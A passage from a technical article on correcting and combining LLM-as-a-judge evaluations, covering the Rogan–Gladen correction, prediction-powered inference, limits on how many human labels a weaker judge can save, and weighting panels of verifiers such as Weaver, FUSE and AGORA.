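[ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − π)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J².

With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00002, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way.

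If people had labelled 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, the interval would have been 6.8 points either way. Using the judge's 10,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise in this example, with an interval of 8.5 points either way. Judging more outputs barely helps, because it shrinks only the first term. A million verdicts would narrow the interval only to 8.4 points.

A better judge helps far more. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the interval falls to 3.6 points. It narrows because J rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and because the calibration terms shrink, since error rates near zero are easier to measure.

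For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to both the good outputs and the bad outputs. This way, a judge that makes no mistakes on a few outputs is not treated as certain to be right. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs, 200 calibration outputs and the judge from the example above, the interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time, whatever that score was. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true score, except near the few scores where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

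### Which outputs should people label?

The variance formula multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by π² and the uncertainty about specificity by (1 − π)². If most outputs are good, the calibration set should therefore contain more good outputs than bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind, estimating the judge's error rates, and then aiming for

m₀ / m₁ = (1/r − 1) × √((1 − t) / (1 − s)).

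If 90% of a system's answers are good, the example judge passes 84% of all its answers. With 200 labels, the rule assigns about 50 to bad answers and 150 to good ones. This narrows the interval to 7.6 points, from 9.0 with an even split. In the paper's simulations, the rule also gave shorter intervals than an even split.

But people cannot pick out the bad outputs in advance, and when about 10% of outputs are bad, finding 50 of them would take about 500 labels. A simple random sample of 200, with about 180 good outputs and 20 bad, gives an interval of 7.5 points, so the rule is no better than random sampling here. The rule is more useful when a developer already has outputs known to be good or bad.

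### When does the judge beat human labels alone?

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score has a lower variance than the average of the same number of human labels. They assume a random calibration set, unlimited judged outputs and a reasonably large number of labels. The judge then helps if

π(1 − π) > [ (1 − π) t(1 − t) + π s(1 − s) ] / J².

For judges that are equally accurate on good and bad outputs, this gives:

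| Sensitivity and specificity | True scores at which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 80% | None |
| 85.4% | Break-even at 50% |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

With this correction, a judge that is right 85% of the time yields no saving. A judge that is right 90% of the time stops helping once the system it judges is right more than 83% of the time.

To test the correction on real data, Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. They estimated how often each of six older models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits. The raw scores were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits,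 but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

They also measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges on comparisons that involved one of the models, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. This is probably partly because users can reasonably prefer different answers, so no judge can predict every vote. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help estimate GPT-4's win rate.

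Correcting the scores can even make a ranking worse. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Share of comparisons used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores usually gave the right order, so a noisy correction did more harm than good. With four times as many labels, the correction was precise enough to help.

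### Adding the average difference

The Rogan–Gladen correction wastes some of the information in the human labels because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates. If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample and 120 of them are good, the labels are also direct evidence that about 60% of all outputs are good.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the direct evidence. It takes the judge's average score on a large collection and adds the human average minus the judge's average on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 132 of the 200 labelled outputs, or 66%, while people consider 60% good, a difference of −6 percentage points. If the judge passes 64% of 10,000 other outputs, the estimated share of good outputs is 64 − 6 = 58%.

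All of these methods can be written as

estimate = human average + w × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − its pass rate on the labelled ones).

Human labels alone correspond to w = 0, and plain prediction-powered inference to w = 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction corresponds to w = 1/J. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference chooses the weight that minimises the variance:

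w = Cov(human label, verdict) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(verdict) ],

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number with only a verdict. Here this gives w = 0.63.

The table applies each method to the example. The last two columns show the 95% interval in points either way:

| Method | Weight w | Estimate | Interval with the example judge | Interval if sensitivity and specificity are 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
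| Human labels alone | 0 | 60.0% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.63 | 58.7% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 1 | 58.0% | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 56.7% | 8.7 | 3.5 |

(The weights and estimates are for the example judge. Rogan–Gladen's interval is 8.7 points instead of 8.5 because a random sample contains 120 good outputs and 80 bad ones, not 100 of each.)

The judge's pass rate is 2 points lower on the other outputs than on the labelled ones. By chance, the labelled sample may contain too many good outputs, or the judge may have been lenient on it. The Rogan–Gladen correction treats the whole gap as a result of the first cause. Because this judge shrinks real differences to 60% of their size, the correction lowers the estimate by 3.3 points. The tuned version allows for both causes and lowers the estimate by only 1.3 points.

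The choice of method matters most when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, then J is 0.2 and Rogan–Gladen multiplies any chance difference by five, giving an interval of 34 points either way. The tuned version reduces the weight to 0.19, and its interval is 6.7 points either way, almost the same as for human labels alone. With the ideal weight, the tuned version is never less precise than the human labels. In practice the weight is estimated, so with a small sample the tuned version can be slightly less precise.

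### What each correction assumes

An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it still works when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot until 90% of its answers are good, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 84% of all answers. Using the old calibration set, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 90%, which is correct. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 6-point correction and gives 78%, although the judge's score is now 6 points too low. The tuned version, which relies more on the old human labels, gives 71%.

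Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals. It requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new outputs as on the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts to stay the same, and that difference usually changes when the system's quality does. A developer can meet this second requirement by labelling a fresh random sample of each system's outputs, but this takes more labelling than measuring the judge once and reusing the result.

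Reusing one correction across systems is risky because a judge's error rates can depend on which system wrote the answers. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With one shared correction for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate had Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

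Measuring the judge separately on each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. It estimated the lead at 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still did not include the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with an interval for the difference. A large difference is a good reason not to share a correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and Mistral Large's J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma between 3 and 16 points behind.

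### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Developers often use existing models to judge new ones, which may be better than the judge. The raw scores can then reverse the true order. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. System A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and system B gets the same 80 plus fifteen more, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so A loses five points for its extra correct answers and scores 95%, while B loses fifteen and scores 85%.

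Human labels can correct this bias, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system produces good outputs, no unbiased correction can give a more precise estimate than doubling the number of human labels would.

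The proof starts from the correlation ρ between human labels and verdicts. With unlimited judged outputs, the tuned method's variance is

(1 − ρ²) × π(1 − π)/n,

so n human labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²). For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, ρ² is 0.385 and 200 labels do the work of about 325. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same labels and verdicts.

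The second step is to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no better than the system. Consider 100 answers, of which 90 are good, and a judge that makes 10 mistakes. The value of its verdicts depends on which mistakes it makes:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | ρ² | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It passes every answer | 0 | 100 labels |
| It passes 5 bad answers and fails 5 good ones | 0.20 | 125 labels |
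| It catches all 10 bad answers but also fails 10 good ones | 0.44 | 180 labels |

The last row is the best possible case. Every answer that passes is good, but an answer that fails is equally likely to be good or bad. The judge cannot remove that doubt unless it makes fewer mistakes than the system does.

The argument for the general case measures this doubt. Among outputs that get the same verdict, let g be the share that are good. The variance that the verdict leaves unexplained is g(1 − g), averaged over all outputs. Someone who guessed each label at random, saying "good" with probability g, would be wrong on a share 2g(1 − g). Dorner and colleagues show that, under the theorem's conditions, this error rate cannot average less than the system's own failure rate, 1 − π. So the unexplained variance is at least (1 − π)/2. Dividing by the total variance, π(1 − π), gives

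1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2π),

and one human label can be worth at most 2π labels. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that is 1.8. For one that is right 60% of the time, with a judge that agrees with people no more than 60% of the time, it is only 1.2.

The limit on savings is even lower in the true-or-false example, where the better systems correctly answer every question that the judge does. Every answer the judge marks wrong is then actually right. In such cases, adding the judge's scores makes one human label worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

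A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of answers are good and a judge passes 90% of answers at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time and gives the right average score. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so they save no labels.

### How far does the limit apply?

The theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it grades, so better AI does not remove the limit if both improve together. The limit also applies in many cases where the judge is the stronger model. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, the judge has to agree with people more than 97% of the time to avoid the limit, and a powerful model may not reach that level on subjective questions.

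Judging can also be much easier than answering. A judge with a reference answer or a set of software tests may make far fewer mistakes than the system it grades. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to show that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, one human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could make each label worth up to eight. Cheap models are often good enough for a product, and stronger judges may save many labels when grading them.

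In experiments, the savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 to judge others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the judge's help, each label was worth less than two labels alone, except when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than they were. The savings also stayed below the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers in MT-Bench, though they sometimes came close. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% extra labels.

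A judge can also give a probability instead of a pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues prove that the tuned method has the same limit of two if the judge's probabilities, once recalibrated, are no more accurate than the system. When they used Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities on MMLU, the savings in human labels rose for every system. But for systems about as capable as the judge or more so, one human label used with the judge was still worth less than two used alone.

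The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Dividing the outputs into groups can help if the judge is better than the system on some groups, since the limit applies separately within each one. But this was rare when Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects. No subject exceeded the limit when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and six did when Claude judged GPT-4.

### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

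The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. A method that accepts a small bias may have a lower total error, especially when human labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach by limiting the judge's estimated error rates when fitting the model.

The method starts from a likelihood similar to the label model's in data programming. An output with a human label contributes the joint probability of its label and verdict, such as πs for a good output that passes. An output with only a verdict contributes r if it passes and 1 − r if it fails, with r calculated from π, s and t as before. The method then finds the values of π, s and t that make all the observations most probable. Without bounds, the result is as precise in large samples as tuned prediction-powered inference.

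With 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, knowing the error rates in advance would shrink the interval from 5.4 points to 1.5. But assuming a wrong error rate causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If the developer assumed a specificity of 75% when it was 70%, the estimate would be about 63% instead of 60%, and the narrow interval would exclude the true value. When most outputs are good, an error of the same size in the sensitivity causes a larger bias.

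Shen and colleagues therefore give the method a range for each error rate. They use the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, but at 75% instead of 95%. If the judge passes 108 of 120 good outputs, the sensitivity has to lie between 86% and 92%. If it fails 56 of 80 bad outputs, the specificity has to lie between 64% and 75%. The ranges narrow as the number of labels grows.

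These bounds come from the same labels that the likelihood already uses, so they add no outside knowledge. They are also fairly tight, and each has roughly a one-in-four chance of excluding the true rate. They are meant to keep the fit from moving the judge's error rates too far to account for a chance difference between the two samples. Shen and colleagues prove when using fixed values for the error rates reduces the total error, but their theory does not cover ranges estimated from the same data, so the support for using ranges comes from the experiments.

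Shen and colleagues ran two main tests on real data. In one, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the other, they estimated how many of Alpaca-7B's responses were unsafe, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. They drew 1,000 random samples for each setting and compared the estimates with the rate in the full human-labelled dataset. On both tasks, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods.

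They gained more by sorting the outputs into three equal groups by the judge's confidence and fitting separate error rates in each. This lowered the squared error by up to about 23% for toxic comments and just over 30% for unsafe responses, with the largest reductions when labels were scarce. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. Grouping was not always the best method, and it lost its advantage in some tests when the bounds were very wide.

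## Can learned weights turn many weak AI judges into a better one?

Learned weights can turn many weak judges into a better one, but a plain average of the judges' scores usually gets most of the improvement. Learned weights add the most when some judges are much worse than others. When the judges are about equally good, estimating weights can give worse results than a plain average.

### How Weaver chooses an answer

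Weaver, a system from 2025, applies data programming to AI judges. A language model writes 100 answers to a question, and Weaver tries to pick a correct one. Its labellers are 33 openly available models, which its developers call verifiers. Some are language-model judges that mark an answer as right or wrong. The others are reward models, which learn from human preferences to score each answer.

Weaver works in five steps:

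1. Check every answer to a small share of the questions, usually 1%, against the answer key. The share of correct answers gives the class balance.
2. Turn the scores into votes. Reward models use different scales, so Weaver rescales each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then uses the labelled answers to choose a cut-off, and counts any score above it as a pass.
3. Drop verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote. If 20% to 80% of answers are correct, these are the verifiers that pass fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. If correct answers are rarer than that, Weaver drops only the verifiers that pass more than 80%. If they are more common, it drops only those that pass fewer than 20%.
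4. Estimate the sensitivity and specificity of each remaining verifier from how often each pair agrees, assuming that their errors are independent. Like MeTaL, Weaver looks for the values that best match all the pairs at once.
5. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and choose the answer with the highest.

Suppose two lenient verifiers each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, while a strict one has 50% and 95%. A pass from a lenient verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25, and a fail multiplies them by 0.10/0.60 = 0.17. For the strict verifier, the factors are 10 and 0.53. Passing only the two lenient verifiers therefore multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7, while passing the strict verifier and just one lenient verifier multiplies them by 3.8. Weaver chooses the second answer, although each has two votes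 out of three.

A wrong class balance distorts the earlier estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't affect this last step, because the class balance multiplies the odds of every answer by the same amount.

### How many labels does it need?

Weaver's developers describe the labelled data it needs as minimal, but their appendices show that the system depends on labels in several places.

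Weaver uses cut-offs to turn judges' scores into votes, and choosing good cut-offs takes some labelled data. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, it averaged 79.0% on four benchmarks. It reached 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, and further labels didn't improve it. (Another table in the same appendix gives 87.5% for 1% too.) Turning scores into votes also loses information. When the developers fitted weights by logistic regression, using the original scores rather than votes raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points on five benchmarks. Weaver still uses votes because its agreement equations require them, and because a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different reward models.

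Dropping verifiers that passed or failed almost everything raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%. This kind of filter needs only the votes and the class balance, but the best version varied by benchmark. On maths questions, dropping only the verifiers that failed almost everything gave 93.4%, compared with 90.8% for dropping both kinds. Using the best filter for each benchmark would give an average of 87.4%, close to Weaver's headline score, but identifying it requires labels. Weaver's developers had also already used labels to exclude reward models that did no better than random choice on the benchmarks' training sets.

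An optional version of Weaver divides questions into groups by difficulty and fits separate accuracies in each. The developers measured difficulty by the share of correct answers to each question, which requires a correctness label for every answer. Nobody would have those labels in practice. Grouping and tuned cut-offs together raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8% for answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using more groups mostly made results worse. According to one table, Weaver's headline scores were obtained without groups, but in another table its headline score on one benchmark, 90.2%, appears only with two groups.

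How much work the remaining labels take depends on the task. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts 5% of one 500-question maths benchmark as 2,500 labels, because each of the 25 questions has 100 answers. A program can check all 2,500 answers against a key with 25 solutions, but if they were essays or customer-service replies, somebody would have to read every one.

Vote rates alone can also be a poor guide to which verifiers to drop. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used Weaver to check whether room plans and posters matched a written description. Their verifiers were programs written by GPT-5.4, and most of the layouts were bad. Weaver failed when it used its own filter to drop verifiers. When most layouts are bad, a verifier that rejects nearly everything has a normal-looking vote rate, even if it also rejects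 the few good ones.

Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled about ten layouts per task and kept the verifiers that did well on them. With this filter, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote, logistic regression or the single best verifier. But ten labels are very few for judging a verifier, and if good layouts are rare, the ten may include only one or two good ones.

A developer with enough labels to measure every judge may not need to drop the weak ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using a limited set of labels to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges. Once a poor judge's errors are known, it does little harm because it gets a small or negative weight. It does more harm when the weights are estimated from how the judges agree with each other, since too many bad judges can lead the model to the mirror-image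 solution, where it treats the bad judges as the accurate ones.

### How much do the weights add?

Weaver's developers tested it on four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The averages were:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
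| Most common answer (majority vote) | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with a single answer per question, are both old models, so the useful part of this result is the comparison between methods. But the ten reward models are a weak baseline for that comparison. The developers took them from the top of a general leaderboard, and on the hardest science questions, choosing answers by their average score did worse than taking the first answer.

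A very small set of labels was not enough on its own to learn good weights. The developers reported an average loss of 20.1% from fitting weights on 1% of the labels. On maths questions, for example, logistic regression fitted to these labels scored 70.5%, compared with 93.4% for Weaver. The 500 maths labels came from only five questions, so they carried much less information than 500 independent labels.

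Lee and colleagues reran Weaver on the same answers and verifier scores, with labels for 5% of the questions, and included a plain average of the verifiers' scores. The figures below are averages over five sets of questions:

| Method | Answers from Llama 3.3 70B | Answers from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 67.6% | 52.3% |
| Plain average of verifiers' scores | 77.9% | 60.1% |
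| Logistic regression on the labels | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| Weaver | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| FUSE, without labels | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Perfect choice | 88.6% | 96.9% |

For the larger model, Weaver scored 14 points higher than choosing the most common answer, but the plain average already scored ten points higher. Logistic regression matched Weaver once it had five times as many labels. In the rerun, Weaver scored 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 72.1% in the original results, so the original headline average may be a little high.

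FUSE, introduced by Lee and colleagues, chooses its cut-offs without labels. It uses the three-way covariance of the verifiers' votes, which is calculated by multiplying together how far each of three verifiers' votes is from its own average, then averaging that product over many answers. If the verifiers' errors are independent, dividing this covariance by the ordinary covariance of two of the verifiers should give a number that depends only on the third. FUSE searches for cut-offs that make each verifier's number vary as little as possible across pairs of the others. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracies, uses them to label the answers provisionally, and fits its final weights to those labels.

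FUSE can do all this separately for each question, so it can adjust when a verifier is good at algebra but poor at chemistry. Weaver normally uses one set of accuracies for a whole collection, which worked less well when Lee and colleagues mixed questions from the five sets. With the smaller model's answers, Weaver scored 60.1%, the plain average 63.0% and FUSE 64.4%. When all the labels came from science questions, Weaver dropped to 58.4%, almost six points behind the plain average.

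Weights also added little on harder questions with newer models. On problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, the plain average and FUSE both scored 63.8% and Weaver scored 62.1%, a difference of two questions out of 123. The nine verifiers used were similar in quality and made nearly independent errors, so weights had little to correct.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, picking one of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers at random gave a correct answer 52.1% of the time. Weaver scored 51.2%, the plain average 51.4% and FUSE 54.3%. With 649 questions, gaps this small could be due to chance, but none of these methods did much better than picking at random.

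### Why choosing an answer is different from grading

Weaver's 87.7% is the share of questions for which it chose a correct answer, not the share of answers it would grade correctly. Verifiers that score every answer too high can still rank the answers well, so a developer who wants to know how often a chatbot is right still needs to correct the verifiers' pass rate with human labels.

Choosing among many answers has its own difficulty, because the verifiers have many chances to pass a wrong one. Suppose a panel passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system chooses at random among those that pass. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, about two wrong answers also pass, and the choice is right about 97% of the time. If only two are correct, the panel's error rates are the same, but about five wrong answers pass and the choice is right less than a third of the time.

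Weaver has trouble when few of the answers it chooses from are correct. Its developers report that it often failed to find the right answer on AIMO 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Only about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to these problems were correct, and for 72% of the problems, fewer than one in ten were. Generating more answers helped because it produced more correct ones. On science questions, Weaver chose a correct answer from the same small model's 100 attempts 47% of the time, although at least one attempt was correct for 95% of the questions. Some of that 95% is luck, since the questions are multiple choice and 100 attempts will often include a correct guess.

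Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers also takes a lot of computation, so Weaver's developers trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to predict its probabilities, much as data programming trains an end model on the label model's output. When trained on 80% of the hard science questions, the small model cut the computation by about 97% and kept 98% of Weaver's accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 52.7% when it was trained on only 20% of the questions.

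### Weighting judges that give grades

When judges rate answers from 1 to 5, turning their scores into pass-or-fail votes loses information, because a 4 and a 5 may both become a pass. The full Dawid–Skene model keeps all five grades, but it must estimate 20 error rates for each judge, and a few hundred items are too few to estimate many of them well.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the 20 to five by using the order of the grades. The method assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that the probability of a judge giving it a grade of at least k is

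P(grade ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The formula comes from educational testing. The four thresholds βₖ describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low thresholds. α measures how strongly the judge responds to quality. If β is 1 for a grade of 4 or more, a judge with α = 2 gives 4 or more to 27% of average items (θ = 0) and 73% of good ones (θ = 1). A judge with α = 0.2 does so for 27% of average items and 31% of good ones, so its grades carry almost no information about quality.

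AGORA estimates all these numbers with an EM algorithm and no human labels. The weight of a judge's grade grows roughly with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the weight. If judges grade several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how closely these are related, so an item's coherence grades can improve the estimate of its relevance.

Ahn tested AGORA on summaries, chatbot replies and translations that people had already rated. Ten language models served as judges, and Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from them. The table shows how well each method's scores ranked the items, measured by their Spearman correlation with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

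| Items | Plain mean | Mean without the judge that agrees least | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 summaries | 0.518 | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| 1,600 summaries | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 50 chatbot replies | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| 360 chatbot replies | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| 50 translations | 0.441 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

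AGORA beat the plain mean in at least 95% of panels on every benchmark. The panels overlap heavily, since only 252 groups of five can be drawn from ten judges, so this is weaker evidence than 100 separate experiments would be. The gains are also small, at most 0.027. For summaries, leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others gave about 70% of the gain, and for 50 translations this did slightly better than AGORA.

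A single good judge can do nearly as well as a weighted panel. Gemma 4 31B alone scored 0.566 on all the summaries, almost the same as AGORA's average over the random panels. But the developer has to know which judge to pick. Choosing the judge that agreed most with the others gave 0.560 for summaries, but for chatbot replies it gave 0.672, well below the plain mean.

### When do weights overtake the plain mean?

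Ahn also works out how many items AGORA needs before it beats the plain mean. The mean has a fixed loss, because it gives good and bad judges the same weight. AGORA has a loss from estimating the weights, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N items. The break-even point is therefore

N = (estimation loss per item count of one) / (the mean's fixed loss).

When judges differ only slightly in reliability, the mean's loss grows with the square of that variation, so halving the variation quadruples the number of items AGORA needs.

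In one example, five judges' scores have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with true quality. The ideal weighting gives the best judge 4.7 times the weight of the worst, yet the weighted score has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, compared with 0.86 for the plain mean. Independent errors partly cancel in any average, so the mean is hard to beat by much. In simulations of this example, AGORA beat the mean in 47% of datasets with 25 items and 96% of those with 100.

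AGORA also needed few items to beat the mean on the real benchmarks. With 25 items, it beat the mean in eight of ten panels for summaries, nine of ten for chatbot replies and four of ten for translations. With 50 items, it beat the mean in nine of the ten translation panels.

With more than two grades, Dawid–Skene needs more data than AGORA because it estimates more error rates per judge. Ahn calculates that, for large samples in a simulated case where both models were correct, Dawid–Skene would need about 3.6 times as many items to be equally accurate on a three-point scale, and 12 times as many on a five-point scale. On the real data, AGORA's lead was 0.026 to 0.030 with 50 items but only 0.001 to 0.012 with the full sets. Part of the lead on small sets may come from how Ahn fitted the models, because only AGORA had a penalty to keep its estimates from becoming extreme. With two grades,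 such as pass and fail, both models have the same number of error rates per judge, so AGORA's theoretical advantage disappears.

Weights are most useful as protection against bad judges. Ahn added judges that gave random grades to panels of five or seven, and scored 50 summaries:

| Random judges added | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.497 | 0.550 |
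| 8 | 0.410 | 0.438 | 0.548 |

Random judges are easy to detect because they agree with nobody. AGORA offers no such protection against a bias that all the judges share.

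## How many independent opinions does a panel of AI judges hold?

A panel of nine AI judges can provide about as much information as two judges whose errors are unrelated. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, and ordinary weighting also helps little when the judges are about equally good. Reported gains are larger for methods that model the cause of the shared errors, but those tests used different judges and weaker baselines.

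### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the number of independent opinions on a panel with a formula from survey sampling. A pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten people in ten households, and the formula calculates how many independent people would provide as much information as the one household.

To apply it to judges, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of k judges' scores has variance v, and that any two judges' scores have correlation r. The share of the panel that is wrong on an item is the average of the k scores. Its variance comes from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

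[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges held 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

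| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.391 | Effective votes if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, although the real correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.60. A version without that assumption gave an estimate of 2.16. Both versions need human labels to show which verdicts are wrong. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled items.

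The effective number measures how much noise averaging removes, not how accurate the votes are. In the earlier example, the three labellers with shared errors have about 2.5 effective votes, but the best of them alone is more accurate than their majority vote.

### Nine judges on 1,000 items

Kohli's panel came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now older models. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items with 100 human annotations per item, and Kohli treated the most common annotation as the truth. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

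On MNLI, the main dataset, a majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

A simple invented panel comes close to these results. Suppose each of nine judges is right 87% of the time on 70% of the items and 23% of the time on the other 30%, perhaps because those contain a misleading phrase. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent within each group of items. Each judge is then right on about 68% of all items, like Kohli's average judge, and two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39. With two possible labels, the majority is right 71% of the time, and when the panel is unanimous, it is right 88% of the time. If the judges were equally accurate but their errors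 were independent across all items, the majority would be right 87% of the time.

Adding judges to this invented panel makes it slightly worse. Five judges score 71.3%, nine score 70.8%, and a very large panel scores 70%, because it gets every ordinary item right and every misleading one wrong. Similarly, on MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

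Changing the prompt did not make the judges more independent. With different wording, a different order of labels or more random sampling, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Shared mistakes or just hard items?

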